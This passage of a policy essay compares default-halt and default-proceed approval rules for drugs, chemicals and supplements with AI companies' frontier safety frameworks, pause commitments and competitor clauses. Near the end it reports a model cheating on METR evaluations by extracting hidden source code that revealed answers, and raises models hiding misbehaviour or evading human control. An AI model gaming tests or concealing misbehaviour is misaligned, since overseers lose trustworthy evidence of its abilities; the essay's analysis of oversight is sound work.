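| Middle trials | Up to several hundred | Acceptable results from the first volunteers | The trial can go ahead |
| Large trials | Several hundred to several thousand | Early evidence that the drug works | The trial can go ahead |
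| General sale | Possibly millions | Substantial evidence that the drug works and adequate tests of its safety | The drug stays off the market |
| Continued sale | Possibly millions | Reports of side effects, but no fresh proof unless doubts arise | The drug stays on the market |

The halt threshold explains why the default changes at the point of sale. In a first trial, doctors watch a few dozen volunteers who have accepted the risk, so the loss from a mistake (L) is fairly small. The benefit (B) can be large, because without trials nobody could learn whether the drug deserves approval. Once the drug is on general sale, a mistake can harm far more people before anyone notices it.

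Kelsey's tactic of finding applications incomplete has also become an official step. Under current federal regulations (eCFR), the FDA has 60 days to decide whether a marketing application is complete enough to review. A 180-day review period follows, but the drug still can't be sold without approval.

### What review deadlines did after 1992

By the 1980s, patients and companies were complaining about long waits. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviews. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers and agreed to target dates. It aimed to finish most standard reviews within 12 months, later ten, and urgent ones within six. The gate remained default-halt, because a drug still isn't approved if the FDA misses its target date, and the FDA can meet the target by turning the drug down.

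Even so, the deadlines may have affected safety. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that approvals had bunched up in the weeks just before the deadlines. They also found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with similar drugs approved at other times. These drugs also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 3.3 times the odds of having a version discontinued by the manufacturer.

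The first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff also challenged the data in the same journal, saying that it contained errors and that their own corrected figures didn't support the finding. Carpenter's group defended its conclusion, and in 2012 he and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

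Haste is a plausible explanation, but difficult applications may also take longer and so end up close to the deadline. The evidence is too weak to show how much harm the deadlines did, but it suggests that reviewers at a default-halt gate can become less careful when they are short of time, even though nothing happens automatically when the time runs out.

### Different standards for different diseases

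Drug regulators can also keep default halt but change how much evidence they demand. A conventional trial gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what that chance should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States if regulators weighed the harm from approving an ineffective drug, mainly its side effects, against the harm from rejecting one that works.

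For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best figure was between about 24% and 28%. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. If companies tested 1,000 ineffective drugs for each disease, about 25 for each would pass under the usual standard. Under the calculated standards, about 240 to 280 would pass for pancreatic cancer and 12 to 15 for prostate cancer.

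These figures depend on how the calculation values a year of life and the harm from side effects, and on how many of the drugs in trials work. But whatever the exact figures, the halt threshold implies that a regulator should accept weaker evidence when patients lose more by waiting. Even at 25%, the gate would be default-halt, since a company that ran no trial would get no approval.

Thalidomide shows that the right decision about a drug can vary with the disease. Doctors later found that it relieved a painful complication of leprosy, and Kelsey accepted that even the worst drugs may have a use where the benefits justify the risks. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for that complication, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy.

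### Why AI models are harder to review than drugs

A drug-style regulator for AI couldn't copy all of this, because drugs are easier to test. An approved drug stays the same. As Kelsey describes it, an application includes evidence that the manufacturer can make the drug identically every time. An AI developer may change a model every few weeks, and a small update can alter its behaviour, as happened with GPT-4o in 2025. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new review.

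Drug trials also have outcomes that doctors know how to measure, such as survival or the size of a tumour. There is no comparable measure of whether a model would try to escape human control. Requiring "substantial evidence" is much less useful if experts don't agree on what to measure.

A controlled trial randomly assigns patients to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment, so the difference between the groups shows what the drug does. Such trials can also measure some effects of AI, such as whether a chatbot helps students learn. They work badly for cyberattacks or the spread of false information, because these can harm people who never used the model, so no group is truly unexposed. An AI model, unlike a drug, may also recognise that it is in a trial and act differently.

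The 30-day rule for first trials may be the hardest part to copy. A bad drug harms mainly the people who take it, so testing it on only a few dozen volunteers limits the damage. But a model under test can harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so default proceed in early testing would make sense only if the developer had first shown it could contain the model.

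## Chemicals and food supplements, where the regulator had to show harm

In 1962, Congress required drug companies to wait for approval before selling new drugs. But its laws on industrial chemicals and food supplements, passed in 1976 and 1994, let most of these products go on sale unless the government objected, and the government had to find the evidence for its objection.

### New chemicals after 1976

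The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers the chemicals in products such as paints, plastics and fuels. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a pre-manufacture notice at least 90 days before starting production. The notice described the chemical, its uses, the expected production and exposure, and any test results the company already had. If the EPA took no action within the 90 days, the company could go ahead.

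Companies didn't have to run any tests for the notice. Congress's audit agency, the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that only about 15% of notices contained health or safety test results. Tests could take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The EPA mostly had to predict a chemical's toxicity from tests of chemicals with a similar structure. One manufacturer checked the predictions for polymers and found them highly accurate for trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for algae.

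Under this default-proceed gate, reviews still led to action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals. Companies withdrew over 1,600 notices, sometimes after hearing that the EPA planned restrictions, and the agency ordered workplace controls or tests for over 1,200 chemicals. It could issue such an order if it had too little information to judge a chemical that might be dangerous. An unclear result could therefore lead to a halt, but only if a reviewer acted in time.

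### Evidence of risk before the tests

About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and they stayed in use. To make a company test one of them, the EPA had to write a regulation. It first had to show that the existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed to it.

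The EPA often couldn't show a possible risk because nobody had run the tests. Exposure was hard to show too, since the agency had to estimate how many people came into contact with a chemical, how, and for how long. Each testing rule took between two and ten years, and by 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. In 1998 it looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in large amounts. Only 7% had results for all six basic types of test, and 43% had none.

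The law also gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals. A company that found a substantial risk had to tell the EPA immediately, but it usually had no duty to report a reassuring result. Testing could therefore hurt a company and rarely helped it. Theories of disclosure predict this incentive at a default-proceed gate.

### The asbestos ruling

A regulator could have strong evidence of danger and still fail to remove a product. The EPA started work on asbestos rules in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

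The 1976 law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection, and to support it with substantial evidence. The court said the agency should have started with the mildest option and compared the costs and benefits of each one, but it didn't say that asbestos was safe. The EPA hadn't calculated the risks that would remain under milder rules, because it thought no exposure was safe.

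The EPA therefore had to prove both that asbestos was dangerous and that no restriction milder than a ban would be enough. Rothschild (2024) writes that after this decision the agency never again tried to ban a chemical under the 1976 law. An AI law could create the same difficulty if it required an objector to show that no milder restriction would make a model safe enough.

### The 2016 reform

In June 2016 Congress reversed the default for new chemicals. A company can now make one only after the EPA has made a formal finding about its risk and taken any action the finding requires. Before then, the EPA made formal findings for about a fifth of notices. Congress also dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and let the agency order tests for its reviews without first showing a possible risk.

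The review period is still 90 days, but the EPA rarely finishes in that time. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) gives these figures for pre-manufacture notices:

| Year | Reviews completed | Within 90 days | More than 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 7% | 53% |
| 2018 | 207 | 3% | 89% |
| 2019 | 292 | 14% | 69% |
| 2020 | 237 | 8% | 70% |
| 2021 | 85 | 6% | 71% |
| 2022 (to 16 May) | 20 | 0% | 90% |

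The EPA doesn't count most of these as missed deadlines, because the companies agreed to suspend the review period. But a company can't start production during a suspension, so it waits either way.

The EPA rarely refused a chemical outright under the new gate. In these 1,163 reviews, it approved 504 chemicals without restrictions and 646 with them. It told companies to wait for more information in 13 cases and banned nothing. These figures leave out the notices that companies withdrew, some of which might have ended in a refusal.

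The EPA blamed the delays mainly on a lack of staff. Its budget for this work stayed roughly level for six years after the reform. In 2022 its toxics office had the equivalent of 305 full-time staff and estimated that it needed 374. That June, the division that reviews new chemicals had only two people to assess risks to human health. Companies caused some of the delay by sending information late, so reviewers had to redo their work.

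A shortage of staff can also make reviews less reliable. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023) found that limited resources affected record-keeping and quality checks.

Manufacturers say the delays are damaging. In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 of 19 manufacturers reported delays, and six said the process favoured existing chemicals over new ones. One had withdrawn a bid for a large government contract because it couldn't predict when the review would end. SOCMA (2026), a trade group, reports that 70% of the companies it surveyed had cancelled projects because of delays. SOCMA was lobbying for faster reviews at the time, so its figure is weaker evidence than GAO's interviews, though those don't represent the whole industry.

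Industry groups also argue that new chemicals are usually safer than the ones they replace, so slow reviews prolong people's exposure to the older ones. An environmental group told GAO that speed was the wrong measure because Congress wanted a thorough review before sale. The group thought companies could shorten the wait by submitting better information. Both arguments have merit, and the industry's is strongest for chemicals that would replace something known to be harmful.

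### What the same shortage did to old chemicals

When a chemical is already on the market, a slow review lets its use continue. The 2016 law set deadlines for evaluating these chemicals, and the EPA missed the deadline for nine of the first ten. Most uses of the ten continued during the evaluations, and the EPA eventually found that all ten posed an unreasonable risk. They aren't typical, because the EPA had picked them from a list of chemicals it was already worried about.

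Asbestos was one of the ten. In March 2024 the EPA banned the only type that companies still imported, 45 years after it started work on asbestos rules, and gave some factories up to 12 more years to stop using it.

An understaffed agency tends to leave each gate at its default, which keeps new chemicals off the market while old ones are still sold. Similarly, if an AI regulator reviews only new models, people could be left using an older, less safe model while its replacement waits for review.

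Reviewing similar products together can shorten a queue. The EPA tried this with biofuels, combining six risk assessments into a single report. More money would also help. Company fees pay for about a quarter of the new-chemicals programme, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026).

Some in Congress would rather limit how long reviewers can take. A Republican draft from January 2026 would make it harder for the EPA to get extra time (Borst, 2026, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*). A tighter limit without more staff could make the reviews less careful. Congress has postponed the changes and extended the agency's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026 (National Law Review, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

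### Europe's "no data, no market" rule

The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in June 2007, made companies supply data on old chemicals as well as new ones. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, and may not sell it otherwise. The registration must include information about the substance's hazards, and more is required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Companies had to register existing chemicals by deadlines between 2010 and 2018, starting with the largest volumes.

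By the last deadline, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances in Europe. The American testing rules had covered fewer than 200 in their first quarter-century. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because companies in Europe could fill gaps with old studies or with results from similar chemicals. Still, threatening to stop sales got far more information out of companies than requiring the regulator to justify each request.

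Much of that information was poor. The agency checks that a new registration is complete, but not that the data are adequate, and the company can normally start production if it hears nothing within three weeks. The agency originally had to examine only 5% of files in depth, and the EU later raised this to 20%. In 2018 the agency found important gaps in about three-quarters of the files it examined, though it tends to choose files that look suspicious. German government scientists screened the files for the highest-volume chemicals more broadly and reported that year that about a third failed at least one requirement.

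REACH therefore gives companies the burden of production but, for most chemicals, not the burden of persuasion. A company with a gap in its file can usually keep selling the chemical while it fills the gap. The rule is stricter for some of the most hazardous substances, which the EU puts on an authorisation list. Companies must stop using a listed substance by a set date unless they win permission for a particular use.

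### Ephedra

Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, American companies can sell dietary supplements, such as vitamins and herbs, without FDA approval. A company generally has to notify the FDA 75 days before selling an ingredient that wasn't on the American market before October 1994, and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe. Older ingredients don't require this notice. To remove a supplement from the market as unsafe, the FDA ordinarily has to show that it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk" when people use it as the label suggests.

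The first big test of this standard was ephedra, a herb that companies sold for weight loss and energy. It contains ephedrine, a stimulant that can raise blood pressure and strain the heart.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1993 to September 1995 | Texas health officials receive about 500 reports of harm, including several deaths |
| June 1997 | The FDA, with more than 800 reports, proposes limits on the dose and on how long people take it |
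| July 1999 | GAO criticises the FDA for basing its dose limit on only 13 reports |
| April 2000 | The FDA withdraws the proposed limits |
| December 2000 | Christine Haller and Neal Benowitz publish a review of 140 reports and judge that ephedra definitely or probably caused 31% of them and possibly caused another 31% |
| August 2002 | Metabolife, a leading seller, agrees to hand over more than 13,000 complaints |
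| February 2003 | Steve Bechler, a baseball player who had taken ephedra, dies of heatstroke; the RAND research institute reports on more than 16,000 complaints |
| April 2004 | The FDA's ban takes effect |
| August 2006 | A federal appeals court upholds the ban |

The ban came about ten years after the first Texas reports, partly because complaints are weak evidence of cause. Millions of people took ephedra, and some of them would have had heart attacks or strokes anyway. RAND found only about 20 serious cases with good records and no other obvious explanation. The clinical trials it reviewed had too few participants to detect a serious harm that affected fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people.

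A large trial could have produced better evidence, but the companies could sell ephedra without one. They also had no legal duty to pass complaints on to the FDA. Metabolife told the agency in the late 1990s that it knew of no serious harm to its customers, and its founder later pleaded guilty to lying to the agency.

The FDA eventually won by comparing ephedra's risks with its small benefits. In RAND's review, users lost only about two pounds (0.9 kg) a month more than people taking a placebo, and there was no good evidence about long-term weight loss. The FDA combined this with the complaints and the known effects of ephedrine on the heart. A manufacturer persuaded a trial judge in 2005 that the agency hadn't proved low doses were dangerous, but the appeals court accepted the FDA's reasoning. The FDA could therefore show "unreasonable risk" without being certain that ephedra had killed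 people, but it still had to assemble the case.

In 2006 Congress required supplement companies to send the FDA reports of serious harm within 15 business days. An AI law that requires objectors to prove harm would need a similar duty from the start, because the developer holds most of the records of what its model has done.

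## What AI companies' safety frameworks do by default

Legislatures set the defaults for drugs, chemicals and supplements, but developers of advanced AI have mostly set their own, in published documents called frontier safety frameworks. The best known are those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Most of these frameworks take the if-then form described earlier. In the capability step, the company tests whether a model has reached a threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. If it has, the safeguard step halts release until the people in charge judge the safeguards sufficient.

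Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google accepts a model for further development and deployment if the company's assessment indicates that the model has reached no threshold. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", general release requires a safety case and a decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same structure, with thresholds called High and Critical. Anthropic dropped this structure from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. It now publishes regular reports that weigh its models' risks against their benefits, and promises to halt only in certain situations.

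| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the gate | No automatic trigger for most decisions | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A threshold for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research or evading human control |
| Who produces the evidence | Company experts, sometimes with outside feedback | Company staff, with outside testers in some cases | Company staff, with outside experts as needed |
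| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Who may object | Staff can report breaches; the board and a trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Staff can raise concerns; a board committee oversees decisions | Google mentions escalation procedures without describing them |
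| What limits training | A promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors | A halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Security must be adequate |
| What limits internal use | The same promise, plus reports on the riskiest models | Safeguards before large-scale use at High cyber ability | A review of high-risk uses, for some thresholds |

### Where an unclear result leads

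The burden of proof in this structure depends mainly on the capability step. If a company can proceed unless its tests show that a model has reached a threshold, a weak test lets the model through without applying the safeguard step's strict rules. If the company has to rule the threshold out, the same weak test means the model must go through the safeguard step.

Anthropic took the stricter approach in October 2024, when it began requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. An unclear result therefore counted against proceeding.

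OpenAI's 2025 text allows more discretion. The Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is below a threshold if its scores on automated tests stay under preset levels, or it may ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, adds that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI says it did this "out of an abundance of caution", and it doesn't commit to doing so again.

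Google sets "alert thresholds" that should give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model sets one off, staff assess how close it is to that level. If they decide it is still far away, they may move the alert threshold. For stealth, however, uncertainty is enough to trigger the gate, because a model reaches the stealth threshold when, given its abilities and without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control.

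Treating an unclear result as a crossed threshold is much less burdensome if good safeguards already exist. In the earlier example of 10,000 models, halting every model with an unclear result was worthwhile only if a false release was more than about 17 times as bad as a false halt. Suppose the company could instead add safeguards that made those models safe to release, and that this was a tenth as burdensome as a halt. Adding them after every unclear result would be worthwhile even if a false release were only twice as bad as a false halt.

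By contrast, OpenAI's rule in April 2025 for its Critical level was to halt further development until it had a standard for safeguards at that level, which it did not yet have. A company with that rule has much more to lose from admitting that it can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold.

### Training and use inside the company

The frameworks are strictest about releases to customers. Google requires its review of safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by staff. For the thresholds on AI research and evading human control, the review also covers "high-risk" internal uses. In both cases, training can continue if security is adequate.

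OpenAI's framework covers some agents that only its staff use. A model with High cyber ability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps every researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and reaching that level triggers only security requirements.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff may be using the model throughout that time, so outsiders learn about the risk but have no chance to object before the model is used.

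Other companies differ on whether a dangerous result stops training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Meta's promise to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't mitigate the risk. As of December 2025, xAI had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development.

### What rivals' releases can excuse

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

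These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models in ordinary reviews, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require a special announcement for this. Google's reviewers may likewise reason that a release adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already public. Meta builds the comparison into the threshold itself, which depends on how far a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. A model might therefore stay below the threshold because attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

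This reasoning is strongest for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds less danger than the first. The reasoning is much weaker for models that might escape human control, because each one is a separate source of danger regardless of what rivals have released. Google's framework partly reflects this difference. It includes rivals' models among the factors for reviewing misuse safeguards, but not among the corresponding factors for AI research and misalignment. For security, however, Google may accept matching other companies' protection in both cases.

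### Discretion and moving thresholds

Company leaders can also open the gate by deciding that the evidence is good enough. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group, which aims to suggest steps that are as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Critics could at least check a limit such as 1 in 100,000.

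*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly argues that Google's framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, interprets the policy and helps propose changes to it. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

A company can also change a threshold before a model reaches it. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, arguing that it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive", since the need for a wider response didn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part. OpenAI's 2026 document for regulators includes manipulation again, but without a developed threshold. OpenAI thinks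 monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Under the July revision, a model doesn't meet the second test if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic says the test is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress, which it admits has been hard to define.

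The wording affects more than one rule. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models past this threshold. Anthropic is also automatically required to get an outside review only if a model is past the threshold and the company has removed important information from the public report. Raising the threshold would therefore postpone all of these commitments.

Some revisions have made the rules stricter. OpenAI added safeguards against misaligned models in 2025, and Google added lower thresholds in 2026 for risks that are significant but not severe. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, the power to demand outside reviews.

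The companies can also rewrite the whole framework. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect. OpenAI's 2026 document allows the company up to 30 days after a significant change to publish it. Neither rule requires a waiting period for outsiders to respond before a weaker version applies to a model.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

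According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in September 2023 to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

The October 2024 version kept the commitment but added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the overall risk. The company said it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

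Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But under that version, the security standard for models that could help make weapons no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that criminals were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model.

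The capability step was meanwhile getting harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model hadn't crossed a threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

In Version 3.0, released two weeks later, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. It recommends that all developers of dangerous models make a strong argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely, which is close to default halt. Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard alone, but it still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

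The current text, version 3.4, commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead:** it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- **Competitors are careful:** it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

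Uncertainty about competitors now favours proceeding. In the first situation, Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" of its lead, and the duty ends once it no longer believes that lead is significant. In the second, the duty doesn't arise if even one competitor is careless or secretive. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of confirming that each of four competitors was careful, it would have only a 41% chance of confirming this for all four.

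Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it now says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. Pausing, once a general duty, is therefore now an option with two conditional duties attached.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's competitor clause has applied to Critical models as well as High ones since April 2025. OpenAI had no Critical models then, and it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before it had one. The document it published for regulators in May 2026 doesn't repeat the clause and rules out deployment if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But OpenAI (2026) announced at the same time that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

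OpenAI had not yet updated its safety framework when it found in August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. Later that month the company said it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The original framework, mostly written in 2023, was out of date for models that could hack on their own. In the new version, OpenAI will have to decide whether a rival's carelessness can still justify weaker safeguards for such a model.

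### Whether a company should halt alone

Anthropic's main reason for giving up its general promise is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stops and others don't, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Google similarly thinks some of its safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

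Caution can put a company at a disadvantage. According to eWeek, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power for training.

A halt by one developer can still reduce the overall risk. Suppose four developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, for a total of about 4%. If one halts and the others don't change, the total falls to 3%. If the other three rush to win its customers and each now adds 1.5 points, it rises to 4.5%. With these invented figures, the halt reduces the risk as long as the others each stay below about 1.3 points. The dispute is therefore partly about how rivals would respond, which none of the three frameworks estimates.

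Critics reply that a rule does little to constrain a company that can waive it. The company decides whether a rival is careless or close behind at a time when it has a finished model and wants to release it. Several companies can also each cite the others as a reason to proceed. But a firmer promise does little good either if the company would abandon it under pressure, and outsiders may rely on it in the meantime. In its current framework, Anthropic at least warns outsiders not to expect it to halt alone.

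Some of the exceptions are partly protected against abuse. Anthropic's board and trust must approve a risk report if comparisons with other developers play a major role in the decision to proceed, and OpenAI must announce any use of its competitor clause. Both requirements make a waiver more visible, but the company or people connected to it still decide. Anthropic thinks its recommendations to the industry would probably work best if third parties judged every leading developer's safety arguments under standards harmonised between countries.

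## What AI companies did when tests could not rule danger out

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly had to apply their frameworks to models with unclear test results. Two published tests, one of beginners in a laboratory and one of a model that cheated, show how much the interpretation of such results depends on who has the burden of proof.

### A laboratory trial and a cheating model

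Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Both groups spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025, where they had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

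The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI finished all three (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). So few succeeded that a trial of this size would usually miss even a true doubling of the completion rate.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial, using a statistical model they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might make success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the AI models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

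A default-proceed gate would require an objector to show that the models were dangerous, and this trial's result of 5.2% against 6.6% wouldn't be enough. If the gate defaulted to halt, the developer would have to show that the models were safe. The trial wouldn't be enough for that either, because its interval reaches 2.62, unless the committee had decided beforehand how much help to beginners it could tolerate.

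If the estimate is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that AI more than doubles success at a typical task, and about a 1% chance that it more than triples it. A committee that halts when the chance of danger exceeds 10% should therefore halt if it considers a doubling dangerous, but proceed if it considers only a tripling dangerous. The trial covered models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, so a committee reviewing a newer model would have to guess how much had changed.

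METR (2026) had a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

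| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of existing models. This is a sensible way to estimate a capability, but a default-halt gate would open on that basis only if the committee accepted the trend and OpenAI's own scores as evidence of safety. A default-proceed gate would open anyway, since three conflicting estimates give an objector little evidence of danger.

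OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR also found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. If so, a clean alignment test result could be as hard to interpret as an unclear one.

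### Releases with extra safeguards

Companies have publicly treated a model as dangerous without knowing that it was on at least four occasions.

| Model | What the company didn't know | What its rules required | What it released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Whether it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, unless Anthropic could show that the model was well short of the threshold | The model, to paying customers, with ASL-3 safeguards |
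| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | Whether it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm | Safeguards for a High model, with discretion over unclear results | The product, to paying subscribers, with the High safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Whether it had High cyber ability | The same | The model, with extra cyber safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, August to September 2026) | Whether it had Critical cyber ability | For a Critical model, safeguards during development as well as before release | The model, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to testers |

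Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models crossed the weapons threshold, but could not do so for Opus 4. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic added filters that block dangerous questions about weapons and made the model's weights harder to steal. It called this decision precautionary and provisional, and said it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold.

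The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used models from about the same time and found a smaller effect, so Anthropic may have been too cautious. But the trial measured practical work, not written plans, and its wide interval includes a factor of 2.5. More than a year after the launch, the public evidence still doesn't settle whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards.

OpenAI's first two decisions were more voluntary than Anthropic's because its framework let it choose how to treat unclear results. OpenAI had prepared for the first decision, and says it set out its planned biological safeguards in June 2025, a month before it launched ChatGPT agent.

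For these three models, treating an unclear result as a crossed threshold caused fairly little disruption, because the companies had suitable safeguards ready or nearly ready. Customers still got the models, although some people with legitimate questions about biology or security probably had more of them refused.

### Astra and the missing safeguards

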